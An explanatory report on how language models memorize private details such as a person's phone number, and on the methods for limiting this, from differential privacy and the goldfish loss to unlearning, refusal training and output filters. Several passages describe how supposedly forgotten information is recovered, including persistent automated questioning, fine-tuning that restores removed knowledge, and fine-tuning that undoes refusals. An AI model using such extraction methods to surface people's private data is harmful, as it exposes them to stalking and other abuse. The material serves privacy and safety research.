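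One remedy is to treat everything about one person as a single record. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting whole users where the data clearly shows who each text belongs to. A company can do this with its customers' emails if every email carries an account number. With web data, a developer would first have to find every page that mentions Elena Marsh, the same search that curation requires.

### The effect on rare facts

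Differential privacy limits the influence of the small town's by-law as much as that of the choir's notice. If the fees appear in only one sequence, the model can learn almost nothing about them. A user who asks for them may then get an invented figure instead of being told that the model lacks the information.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had models write encyclopedia articles from a title, and a program checked each claim against the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, the Wikipedia articles supported 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 and 50.3 percent for a Gemma 2 model trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma. VaultGemma did about as well on these topics as GPT-2, which scored 39.1 percent and could not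 have read the articles because it is older than all of them.

Private fine-tuning had a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on articles about AI products that appeared after its pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9 to 37.7 percent. With private fine-tuning, the share was 33.8 percent at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent at ε = 8, slightly lower than before fine-tuning. Most of the benefit was therefore lost even at ε = 16, where the formal limit is very loose. Private fine-tuning also doesn't protect private details that the model memorized in pretraining.

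Ramesh and colleagues' explanation is that the noise flattens the model's predictions. A model that would have given most of its probability to the right answer instead spreads it over many tokens, including wrong ones. Their tests confirm the flattening, but its link to false claims is less certain.

They also measured how often a fact has to recur before a privately trained model learns it. They trained a small GPT-2 model for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε at 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none. These numbers will not transfer directly to large models, because noise does more damage in a small experiment. VaultGemma answered some trivia questions correctly with ε at 2 because it was trained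 with very large batches. But the results fit Google's own description, in which a fact has to be common for the model to learn it.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

The goldfish loss aims to prevent long recitation while letting the model learn from every document. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed leaving a fraction of the tokens, such as one in four, out of the loss:

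goldfish loss = −(sum of ln p over the tokens kept) ÷ (number of tokens kept)

The model still uses the dropped tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them at those positions. When it later begins to reproduce the passage, it must predict each dropped token from general patterns in language. A wrong prediction usually makes the output diverge from the original.

Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a calculation that assumes the model gives each memorized token a probability of 0.999 and each dropped token a probability of 0.95. If training drops one token in three, the chance of reproducing 256 tokens falls from 77 percent to about 1 percent. For 16 tokens, it falls only from 98 to 75 percent. Each dropped token lowers the chance of reproducing the whole passage, so the method protects long passages much better than short ones.

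The program drops a token if a number calculated from the 13 tokens before it falls in a certain range. The same 13 tokens always lead to the same decision, so identical copies of a text have identical gaps. If the program chose at random each time, a token dropped from one copy would probably count in the next. Using fewer than 13 tokens would stop the model from learning some common phrases. With seven, for example, it might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" with "Power".

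In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. After ordinary training, the model could reproduce 84 of them word for word. With the goldfish loss dropping one token in four, it could reproduce none. In a more realistic test, they mixed 2,000 passages, each repeated 50 times, into 20 billion tokens of web text. A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture with the goldfish loss produced output that overlapped with the passages about as much as the output of a model that had never trained on them. In 81 percent of cases, the output first departed from the original at a dropped token, which supports the explanation that the model has to guess at tokens it was not trained to predict.

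The models did about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests, but they learned less from the same amount of text. A model that drops one in four tokens from the loss has to process a third more text for its loss to include as many tokens as an ordinary model's.

The goldfish loss prevents recitation much better than it prevents memorization. In the realistic test, the researchers could still identify 88.5 percent of the training passages while wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of others. In another test, the model's output often expressed nearly the same meaning as the training text in different words. A model should be able to state Marie Curie's birthplace in its own words, but revealing Elena Marsh's number is just as harmful in a new sentence.

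### The goldfish loss in Apertus

The Swiss team behind Apertus tested the goldfish loss on smaller models, then used it to train a model of full commercial size. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary training could recite 8,000 tokens without an error from 248 of 500 book extracts that had appeared 128 times in its training data. *Apertus* (2025), the team's technical report, compares models trained in the same way with and without the goldfish loss. Dropping only 2 percent of tokens kept recitation low at all three sizes tested, though recitation rose slightly in the largest model for the most repeated extracts. The largest model also scored better than its ordinary counterpart on nearly every standard test.

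To train Apertus itself, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the team again dropped 2 percent of tokens and based each decision on the previous 50 tokens. They planted book extracts in the training data up to 128 times. When they prompted the finished models with part of an extract, the output overlapped with the real continuation no more than with an unrelated book. This held whether the model always chose the most probable token or sampled.

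The exceptions were 22 of 10,672 extracts, in which the overlap was 70 percent or more. All 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web contains many copies of these works with slightly different spacing and line breaks. One extra line break changes which of the next 50 tokens the program drops, so a word dropped from one copy counts in another, and the model can learn the whole text. Developers may want a model to memorize the Constitution, but the same thing would happen with a leaked letter that many websites had formatted differently.

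The method would also miss the choir's notice, because every run of 50 tokens includes at least one of the small changes made each term. The program would drop different tokens each term, so a digit dropped from one version would almost certainly count in the next.

Even a single copy would probably expose the number. If each of the seven digits is one token, a 2 percent drop rate has an 87 percent chance (0.98⁷) of dropping none of them. Dropping one token in four lowers this to 13 percent, but one missing digit leaves 10 possible numbers and two leave 100, which a stalker could try in an afternoon.

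Models can also memorize short secrets after few repetitions. In fine-tuning experiments, *Unmasking the Secret Code* reports that a model with 1.7 billion parameters could often output a four-digit code after training on it four times. But when the model could copy the code from earlier in the input, it hardly memorized the code at all, even after many repetitions. In Elena Marsh's notice, nothing before the number reveals its digits, so the model can't copy them.

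Developers can use the goldfish loss without knowing which documents are private. The Apertus team presents it as a way to protect copyright, and masks personal information separately. Hans and colleagues suggest dropping more tokens from the loss for high-risk sources, but someone would have to identify those sources. A developer could also drop only the digits of every phone number, as the lookup method does with facts it stores outside the model. That would require a program to find the numbers, and such programs make errors.

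### Why memorized text is hard to separate

Another approach is to let the model memorize text and then remove the part that stores it. Several methods try to find the neurons responsible, which are small units that each calculate one number, and switch them off. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) shows why this often damages the rest of the model.

They trained models with about 344 million parameters on 20,000 short children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version of the data, they added random tokens to the repeated stories, as in a canary test. They then used two existing methods to find and switch off the neurons that held the repeated text. One method removed the canaries very effectively but was worse at removing ordinary stories. The other damaged the model's general ability more when it removed ordinary stories than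 when it removed canaries.

Tests with canaries may therefore make removal look easier than it is for real documents. Elena Marsh's phone number falls between the two, because its digits are as arbitrary as a canary but the sentence around them is ordinary English.

A theorem by Ghosal and colleagues helps explain this, though it covers only a much simpler network with two layers. Such a network can memorize an example by using features that only this example has, which would make the memory easy to remove later, or by slightly adjusting the features it uses for everything else. Under the theorem's assumptions, training never converges to the first solution.

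This happens because training of this kind favours the solution with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. Suppose that memorizing the example takes a total change of 3. Making that change in one new place adds 3² = 9 to the sum. Spreading it equally over nine existing places adds only 9 × (1/3)² = 1. The network therefore stores the example in the same weights it uses for general skill, so removing the example disturbs them. Real language models are far more complicated, so the theorem helps explain the experimental result but does not prove that it must always occur.

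### Why simple separation fails

One solution would be to force the separation during training with gradient masking, which lets repeated texts change only one group of neurons and all other texts change only the rest. After training, the developer switches off the first group. This method requires every document to be labeled as repeated or not.

When Ghosal and colleagues tried this, the model became noticeably worse at predicting new text, even before they switched off any neurons. The general neurons could learn nothing from the repeated texts, which also contain useful grammar and vocabulary. Switching off the other neurons made the model worse still, and the damage was greater the longer the model had trained.

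A second theorem, also for a simple network, explains the later damage. The general neurons never receive updates from the repeated text, but they train while the memorizing neurons are active and adjust to those neurons' output. Removing the memorizing neurons therefore leaves a different model from one that never trained on the repeated text.

### Memorization sinks

Memorization sinks are meant to avoid both problems. In each layer, Ghosal and colleagues let every document use and change 70 percent of the neurons in the part of the model that seems to store most facts. The remaining 30 percent form a pool of sinks. Each document has an identifier that determines which 30 percent of the pool is active whenever the model trains on it, so the same sinks are active each time. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

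The method relies on the fact that memorized text tends to fade between repetitions. It fades from the shared neurons because every document changes them. A document's sinks are active less often, so they keep its details for longer. When the document returns, its sinks already help the model predict it well. Training adjusts the model most for tokens it predicts badly, so the shared neurons are then under less pressure to memorize the document. They also don't come to depend on particular sinks, because the active sinks keep changing.

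Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens. Most of the data was web text, with a small part made up of repeated children's stories. After ordinary training, the models predicted the repeated stories far better than new ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of this gap. The models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models did, and at least as well as models trained on each story only once, so the method kept the benefit of repeating useful text.

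The remaining half could still matter for a short secret. If switching off the sinks closed half the gap for Elena Marsh's number, about 12 of its 23 bits would still be missing, and the odds of guessing it would be about 1 in 3,200 instead of 1 in 10 million. Ghosal and colleagues measured whole stories, so the result for a phone number could be better or worse. They have not yet tested the method against deliberate extraction.

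Memorization sinks also depend on giving every copy of a document the same identifier. In the small-scale experiments, the method still worked when up to 10 percent of the repeated documents' identifiers were wrong, but it became much less effective at 50 percent. Exact copies would be easy to label, but the choir's notices would be hard because deduplication usually fails to match them. Most of the notices would get different identifiers and use different sinks, so the shared neurons would be trained on the same phone number term after term, along with the grammar they are supposed to learn.

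Ghosal and colleagues suggest that other labels could make the sinks more selective. For example, if every document from one website had the same identifier, a developer might later be able to remove that site's contribution. But the developer would have to know that the site published private details, and would also lose the rest of its content.

### A penalty that requires no labels

A more recent method comes closer to finding private details by itself. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning on sensitive records such as student essays and medical cases. The model kept memorizing more of the sensitive parts long after it had stopped improving on new records. Stopping training when the model did best on new records prevented much of this memorization, but helped least with rare details, such as phone numbers, in otherwise predictable text.

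Their method divides the records into two halves and trains a reference model on one of them. It then trains the main model on the other half with an extra penalty:

loss for a token = −ln p + w × max(0, ln p − ln p(reference) − t)

Here p is the main model's probability for the token. The penalty applies only when the main model predicts a token better than the reference model does by more than the threshold t, and w sets its strength. When w is 1, the penalty fully cancels the training signal that would make the token more probable. Both models learn to predict patterns that occur throughout the records, such as how doctors describe a symptom, equally well, so the penalty doesn't apply to them. Only the main model learns to predict a phone number that appears in a single record, so the penalty applies and training stops making the number more probable.

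If t is 0.1 and all seven digits of a number stay within the threshold, the main model is at most about twice as likely as the reference model to produce the number. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced memorization of sensitive details almost to the level of a model that had never trained on the records. It made the models only slightly less useful, whereas differentially private training removed most of the gains from fine-tuning. However, the developer has to train a second model and can train the main one on only half of the records.

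The penalty doesn't require anyone to mark the sensitive tokens, but it depends on how rare the text is, not how private. It is close to a direct limit on unintended memorization as formally defined, and it misclassifies the same cases as that definition. A phone number that appears in both halves of the training data isn't penalized, because the reference model learns it too, while the public fees in a by-law that appears only once receive the full penalty.

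This trade-off is reasonable for a hospital, where most of what is unique to one patient's record should stay private anyway, but poor for general web text. The penalty, differential privacy and the goldfish loss all restrict rare content whether or not it is private, and memorization sinks separate documents only after someone has labelled them. A developer who wanted the model to learn the by-law would have to find it among all the other pages that appear only once, then exempt it from the restriction.

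## What can be done after a model has memorized something?

Elena Marsh may find out that a model has memorized her phone number only when a stranger calls her, long after training has ended. The developer could delete the choir's notice and train a new model from scratch, but few developers would repeat a pretraining run for one person. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that retraining a language model takes 900 to 1,800 days on one high-end processor, while adjusting a finished model to forget a text takes about a minute and a half.

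Short of retraining, the developer can try to remove the number from the model's weights or to block it. Blocking stops the model, or the product built around it, from outputting the number but leaves the number in the weights. In the earlier example, a model that gave the number a probability of one half held about 22 bits of unintended memorization about it, in the formal sense. Successful removal would bring that close to zero, making 555-0142 no more probable than any other number, while blocking would leave all 22 bits in place. A user who asks for the number may get the same refusal or wrong answer in both cases, so it is easy to mistake blocking for removal.

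### Why recited text is hard to cut out

Removing a memorized passage would be simple if the model stored each one in its own group of weights. Memorization sinks are meant to create such groups during training. Huang and colleagues looked for these groups in models trained the ordinary way. They continued training a small Pythia model twice from the same checkpoint, once with new passages inserted and once without. This produced two nearly identical models, only one of which had memorized the passages.

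The twin model, which had never seen the passages, predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens correctly. For the other tokens, the researchers copied internal calculations from the memorizing model into the twin to see whether it would then produce the next memorized token. In most layers, more than half of the copies that worked still worked when the twin used its own weights for that layer's calculation, so the memorizing model relied heavily on weights that serve language in general. Copying from a single layer could make the twin produce one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four in a row, so the memory seems to be spread across many layers and positions.

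Another test showed that many tokens in a recited passage don't depend on the prompt that triggered it. A closing bracket, for instance, depended on the opening bracket before it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model memorizes only some of the tokens in a passage and fills in the rest by ordinary prediction.

This may explain why removal methods often damage a model without fully removing the text. Huang and colleagues tested three methods on a 125-million-parameter model, using 50-token passages it had memorized. After gradient ascent, which reverses training on a passage, the model reproduced an average of 19 tokens from the original prompt, but 35 when the researchers tried prompts that began or ended at slightly different points. With altered prompts, the share of passages the model could still complete in full rose from 22 to 56 percent for gradient ascent and a method that changes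 only a few weights. Switching off selected neurons worked better, but the model then often repeated itself.

A model can't work out the digits of a phone number from general ability, so the number is a smaller target for removal than the choir's whole notice. But the model probably connects Elena Marsh with her number using much the same weights it uses for other people's details, including those it is meant to know.

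### Sorting the weights by curvature

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, found a way to reduce recitation without a list of the passages to remove. Their method, described in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), starts from how a model's loss responds to small changes in its weights. A direction here is a fixed combination of changes to many weights. If a small step along it makes the loss rise steeply, the curvature in that direction is high.

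A memorized passage usually has high curvature in a few directions, because slight changes to the weights can stop the model from reciting it. But those directions differ from one passage to another. Suppose that one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, and another has a curvature of 100 for a single text and 0 for the rest. On average, the first direction has a curvature of 1 and the second only 0.1. Directions used for individual passages therefore rank near the bottom.

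The edit works as follows:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. For each table of weights W in the chosen layers, record the list of numbers a that enters it and the gradient g at its output.
2. Calculate two averages, A = average of a·aᵀ and G = average of g·gᵀ. These show which patterns are common in the input and which changes to the output affect the loss.
3. Find the main directions of A and G (their eigenvectors) and the strength of each. A direction from G with strength λ and one from A with strength μ together define one component of W, with an estimated curvature of λ × μ.
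4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to 3 of the 32 layers in OLMo 2 7B and tested it on passages chosen because the model had memorized them. Before the edit, the model recited 99.9 percent of the passages exactly. Afterwards it recited 3.4 percent exactly, or 8.8 percent if up to a quarter of the tokens could differ.

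They also tried an earlier method that uses a list of memorized passages to learn which weights to switch off. It did nearly as well as the curvature edit on other passages from the same source, cutting recitation to 6.0 percent. On historical quotations, which were not on its list, the model still recited 60.0 percent, compared with 16.1 percent after the curvature edit.

The edit lowered the probability the model assigned to the correct token in ordinary text by about 17 percent on average. Its effect on other abilities varied widely.

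| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Sometimes the edited model got only the calculation wrong. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues are unsure whether the model had memorized sums or whether exact calculation needs directions that few other tasks use.

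Among facts, the rarer kinds suffered most. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, moved by only a few points. (The ranking of relations by frequency is approximate, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with a different corpus.)

Such an edit would probably weaken the model's memory of Elena Marsh's number and preserve its memory of Marie Curie's birthplace. But it would also weaken the model's memory of the fees in the small town's by-law, since little else in the corpus uses them. The edit also removed most of the historical quotations, which developers usually want to keep. Like differential privacy, it weakens memory of rare text whether or not the text is private.

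Still, the edited model used a source text almost as well as before, so a developer could supply the by-law from a database.

It is also unclear how well the edit removes short details. When Merullo and colleagues altered the prompts, the average exact match grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, which is long enough to contain a phone number. They do not claim that the edit removes memorized text completely, and they warn that the text is likely to resurface after further training.

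### Unlearning from a list

Most unlearning methods start with a list of texts to forget, and usually another of texts to keep. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. Ordinary training raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, and gradient ascent lowers it in the same proportion. The push therefore gets stronger as the token becomes less likely, and it can ruin the rest of the model if the developer doesn't stop in time.

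Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as forgetting proceeds, by multiplying it by

2rᵝ ÷ (1 + rᵝ)

where r is the passage's present probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β controls how soon the push fades. The factor is 1 at the start. With β = 1, it has fallen to about 0.02 by the time the passage is a hundred times less probable.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compares NPO with five other methods, including SimNPO, AltPO and RMU. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO that doesn't use the original model. AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers, so that the model doesn't produce gibberish. In Elena Marsh's case, AltPO would teach the model a different phone number, which might belong to somebody else. RMU disrupts the lists of numbers the model uses to represent the texts it should forget, while keeping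 those for other texts steady.

The remaining two, ICUL and SPUL, are forms of blocking, although researchers call them unlearning. Both leave the weights unchanged. ICUL puts examples with a wrong answer before the user's question, and SPUL puts a trained sequence of numbers there.

Making a model forget a whole document can also make it forget useful text around a secret. Chu and colleagues studied models that write computer code and had memorized passwords, access keys and contact details. Their method, CodeEraser, applies gradient ascent only to the secret and tries to preserve the code around it. On a model with 7 billion parameters, it reduced memorization of the targeted samples by 93.89 percent and kept 99 percent of the model's performance. Each sample took about 47 seconds, so processing all 50,000 in their collection would take about 27 days.

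Chu and colleagues consider a sample safe once the model predicts it no better than code it has never trained on. For that model, the threshold was 41 percent of tokens predicted correctly. A model that had never trained on Elena Marsh's number would guess about one digit in ten correctly, so a developer would need a much lower threshold for the number itself.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

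Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on the text, so the natural test is to compare it with a model that never did. TOFU, a widely used test, makes this practical by using a small dataset of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs, have it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 authors, and compare it with a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

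The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models. It is close to 0 if they clearly behave differently and high if the test detects no difference. Small samples make differences harder to detect, so a high score on the 40 questions about two authors is weaker evidence than the same score on 400 questions. This could partly explain why ICUL's score fell from 0.405 for two authors to 0.006 for twenty in tests by Gupta and colleagues.

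Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst then checked whether persistent questioning could recover information that counted as forgotten under the standard test. They applied the four methods that change the weights to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. For each of the 40 questions, a second language model wrote prompts in eight styles and revised those that failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

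| Method | Forget quality | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

After unlearning with SimNPO, the model had an almost perfect score on the standard test, yet the prompts recovered nearly as many answers as before unlearning. Microsoft's announcement of the study, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026), distinguishes information that looks forgotten from information that resists recovery.

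The recovery rates are probably too high, but it is unclear by how much. When one of the researchers checked ten answers by hand, the automatic scores were right about seven. Two of the errors counted false answers as leaks. In one, the model's answer described an invented author's parents as an architect and a journalist, but in the training text they were a florist and a game developer. A model that never trained on the invented authors might therefore also appear to leak, and the main results don't include one for comparison. But some recoveries were unmistakable, including one author's birthplace in the exact words of the training text.

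Translating the questions recovered much less. Of 1,116 answers to plain questions in seven other languages, only 33 counted as leaks. The test identified leaks by word overlap with a reference answer, so it could have missed correct answers that were worded differently. However, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting often carries over between closely related languages but can weaken substantially across others, especially when the script differs.

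Results from tests that examine more than the model's answers are consistent with the Microsoft study. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide it. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, some of the 23 models scored about 25 percent on a test with four options per question, no better than guessing. It also reports that when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct one first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

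A model can lose the ability to use a fact in its answers without anyone trying to make it forget. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact after another by repeating statements. For facts the model could no longer use in answers, about 69 percent of the gain in log probability from learning them remained.

Whether a model can recite a text and whether it knows what the text says also need separate tests. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tested several methods for making a model forget news articles and compared the results with a model retrained without those articles. One method reduced recitation to the retrained model's level while keeping 91 percent of the original model's usefulness. No method reduced performance on questions about the articles to the retrained model's level while keeping more than two thirds of the original model's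 usefulness.

### What further training brings back

Further training is a harder test of unlearning than questioning, and many models will undergo it because companies often fine-tune models for their own purposes. 新智元 recounts a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. Accuracy on other supposedly removed facts, which could not be inferred from the first group, returned to as much as 88 percent of its level before unlearning. Training on different facts could not have restored these if they had really been removed.

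*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that models unlearned with the methods that looked best before such training often regained the most afterward. In the worst case, a model that had scored close to chance regained 28 percentage points. Models that the unlearning had barely changed regained almost nothing, because they had lost little.

These experiments concern invented authors and hazardous knowledge, and there is less evidence about phone numbers. But the results suggest that a developer who has made a model unlearn Elena Marsh's number should test for it again after each later round of fine-tuning.

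### Suppressing details inside the model

Some researchers try to stop a model from revealing personal information by altering its internal calculations while it writes. They use a sparse autoencoder to split those calculations into many features, look for one that seems to represent a type of information, such as phone numbers, and suppress it. They usually count this as a success if the model becomes less likely to produce the correct number.

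*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tested feature suppression on three models fine-tuned on invented medical notes. The tests covered three layers in each model and four types of detail (names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses), giving 36 combinations. In 17 of them, suppressing the chosen feature made the correct detail clearly less probable. The researchers then compared the effect with that of random disturbances of the same size, and checked whether the correct tokens had also fallen in the model's ranking. Only one combination, which involved names, passed these checks.

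In one layer of Google's Gemma 2, random disturbances lowered the probability of all four types of detail more than the targeted ones did. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from disrupting the model generally. Two of the failed combinations also lost 12 to 34 percentage points on tests of medical and general knowledge, while the successful combination lost at most one point.

### Refusal training

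Developers of chatbots more often rely on refusal training. During fine-tuning, they train the model on requests for things like a stranger's home address, paired with replies that decline to help. The model can then refuse similar requests about people who appear in none of the examples, so developers don't need to know in advance whose information it has memorized.

Refusal training works best on direct requests that resemble its training examples. It offers less protection when the model produces a private detail that nobody asked for, such as a phone number in the letterhead of a sample letter. It may also make the model withhold the number of a plumber who wants customers to call. Refusal training changes how the model responds, but the memorized details may still be in its weights.

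A narrower version trains the model to refuse questions about particular people. *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article, describes a method from Shi Zenglin's team at Hefei University of Technology for models that handle both text and images. The team replaced the answers to be forgotten with replies such as "I don't know" and fine-tuned the model on those replies, then discarded the parts of the update that conflicted most with knowledge they wanted to keep. In tests on 1,000 invented people, the model was less likely to give the targeted details accurately, even when asked leading questions. But Shi cautions that a model that answers "I don't know" may only have learned to refuse.

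The team also scored whether the answers made sense, because an earlier method had left a model answering every question with the same word. That model would have scored very well on a test that measured only how little it revealed.

### Output filters

An output filter is a separate program that checks what a model writes before the user sees it. To stop copying, the filter can keep an index of every run of, say, 50 tokens in a protected collection. If the model's next token would complete one of these runs, the filter chooses a different token or ends the reply.

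The length of the run determines what the filter catches. At 50 tokens, it would stop long exact copies but let Elena Marsh's number through. At seven, it might catch the number, but it would also block ordinary phrases such as "on the other side of the street". Like exact deduplication, the filter misses text that differs slightly from the protected version, and it would also miss a paraphrase that reveals the same secret. Huang and colleagues point to earlier work by Ippolito and others, in which models that could not output an exact copy produced close variants instead.

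Blocking particular prompts is even less effective. Huang and colleagues expect it to stop very little memorized text, because many different prompts can put a model in the same internal state and so make it produce the same text.

For phone numbers, a filter that looks for the format would work better than one that looks for copied text. It could mask every phone number in a reply unless the user had supplied the number earlier in the conversation or it was in an approved business directory. That would protect Elena Marsh even if nobody had reported her number, and a plumber could ask to be listed in the directory. The filter would make some of the same errors as a program that masks the training data. But it only has to check what the model writes, so a developer might be able to use one of the more accurate detectors that are too slow to run on a whole corpus.

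A filter can also look for specific details that people have reported. The developer then has to store a list of those details, which would do harm if it leaked. Storing only a scrambled form of each entry does little to protect seven-digit numbers, because a computer can quickly try all 10 million possibilities.

### Open-weight models and hosted services

A company that runs a model on its own computers controls every step between the question and the answer. If Elena Marsh reports her number, the company could add it to a filter the same day, and the change would apply to every user at once. The company can also correct the filter when it fails and limit how often someone repeats a request, which makes repeated sampling harder.

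These protections are imperfect, and people have extracted long passages of books from commercial products despite them. They also last only as long as the company maintains them. The number is still in the weights, so it could leak if someone stole the weights or if the company used the same model in a new product without the filter.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. Refusal training is built into the weights, but further fine-tuning can undo it and other safeguards added after training. If the developer publishes a corrected version, people who have the old one can keep using and sharing it.

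Removal therefore matters most for open-weight models, but the standard tests are weak evidence of how well it works on them. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that these tests rely on fixed questions. None of them covers an attacker who has the weights and adapts to the unlearning method, so a good score is more useful to a company that hosts its model than to one about to release the weights.

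Some hosted services let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. Fine-tuning may weaken the model's refusals here too, but the company can still filter everything the customized model writes.

### What the developer has to know

The methods also differ in how much the developer must know about a private detail beforehand. The table shows what would happen to Elena Marsh's number if nobody had noticed that the model had memorized it.

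| Method | What the developer needs | Effect on a number nobody has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature edit | Some memorized passages, to choose the layers | Probably weakens it, along with rare facts |
| Unlearning | The text to forget, and usually text to keep | Little or none |
| General refusal training | Examples of requests to refuse | Withholds it if the request is similar enough |
| Filter for exact copies | The protected text | Usually none |
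| Filter for phone numbers | The usual formats | Hides it if it is in one of those formats |

The methods that don't require a report from Elena Marsh depend on the number being rare, having a recognizable format, or coming up in a recognizable request. These methods wouldn't reliably protect the sentence about the choir's tallest alto, which has no format to search for and could appear in an innocent conversation about concerts.

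If Elena Marsh reports her number, the developer still has to decide what else to put on the list. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that a model can often use related facts it retains to infer one that seems erased. A phone number is hard to infer, but a model may be able to infer someone's home address if it has memorized that they live next door to a particular bakery.

A model can link a person to a detail and a detail back to the person. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tests both directions in models that handle images as well as text. A developer who has stopped a model from answering "What is Elena Marsh's phone number?" should therefore also ask it whose number 555-0142 is.

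## Who has to prevent leaks, and at what stage?

Elena Marsh's phone number can pass through several organizations before it reaches a stranger. Suppose the secretary posts the notice on the choir's website, and a company that builds corpora copies the page along with billions of others. A developer trains a model on the corpus. A software firm fine-tunes the model on its customers' emails, and a hotel uses the fine-tuned model as a chatbot. When a guest asks for Elena Marsh's number, the chatbot gives it correctly.

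One company may do several of these jobs, but each job comes with different information and different options.

| | What they can know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Elena Marsh | That the number is private and whom she gave it to, but rarely that it is in a corpus | She can ask the choir to take the page down, and ask companies to delete or block the number |
| Corpus builder | The text, its web address and how often it recurs, but not the terms on which she shared the number | Which pages to collect, and what to delete or mask |
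| Model trainer | How the model does in tests for memorization, and usually what is in the corpus | Model size, number of passes, training method, and whether to publish the weights |
| Fine-tuner | The new records and often whom they concern, but little about the original corpus | Which records to use, and for how many passes |
| Deployer | What users ask and what the chatbot answers | Filters, limits on repeated requests, and which documents the chatbot can search |

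Elena Marsh knows that the number is private, but she doesn't know where it has gone, and the companies that have it don't know that it is private.

After a leak, it can be hard to tell where the number came from. Stout (2026) points out in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief from the US-based International Center for Law & Economics, that personal information in a chatbot's answer may come from the user's prompt, an uploaded document or a web search instead of the model's weights. The hotel can check its logs for these sources, and the corpus builder can search the corpus for 555-0142, but Elena Marsh can do neither. Membership inference would not settle the question for her. The researcher Ivan Habernal explained in a talk, summarized in RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, that it provides evidence that a text was in the training data but not definitive proof.

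### The case for guarding both ends

One argument holds that corpus builders should prevent leaks before training, and that after training the model should be made to resist extraction. The training objective has no term for privacy, so it could treat a private number differently only if someone had labelled it, and a builder who can label the number can just as easily delete it.

The corpus is also the last place where the number exists as ordinary text with a web address attached. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepts in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. If the builder does not remove the number, developers can only try to make it hard to extract, through refusals, filters and whatever unlearning can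 achieve.

This is right about the formula, but it requires too much of corpus builders. They cannot tell a plumber's advertised phone number from a leaked one when the sentences are identical, and they may not know who will train on the corpus or for what purpose.

Model trainers also share responsibility for preventing leaks. Choosing a larger model makes every copy that the dataset builder missed more likely to leak. Training with differential privacy can protect details that nobody has identified, but the model also loses some rare facts. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue more generally that how much a model memorizes depends on choices its developers make about data and training.

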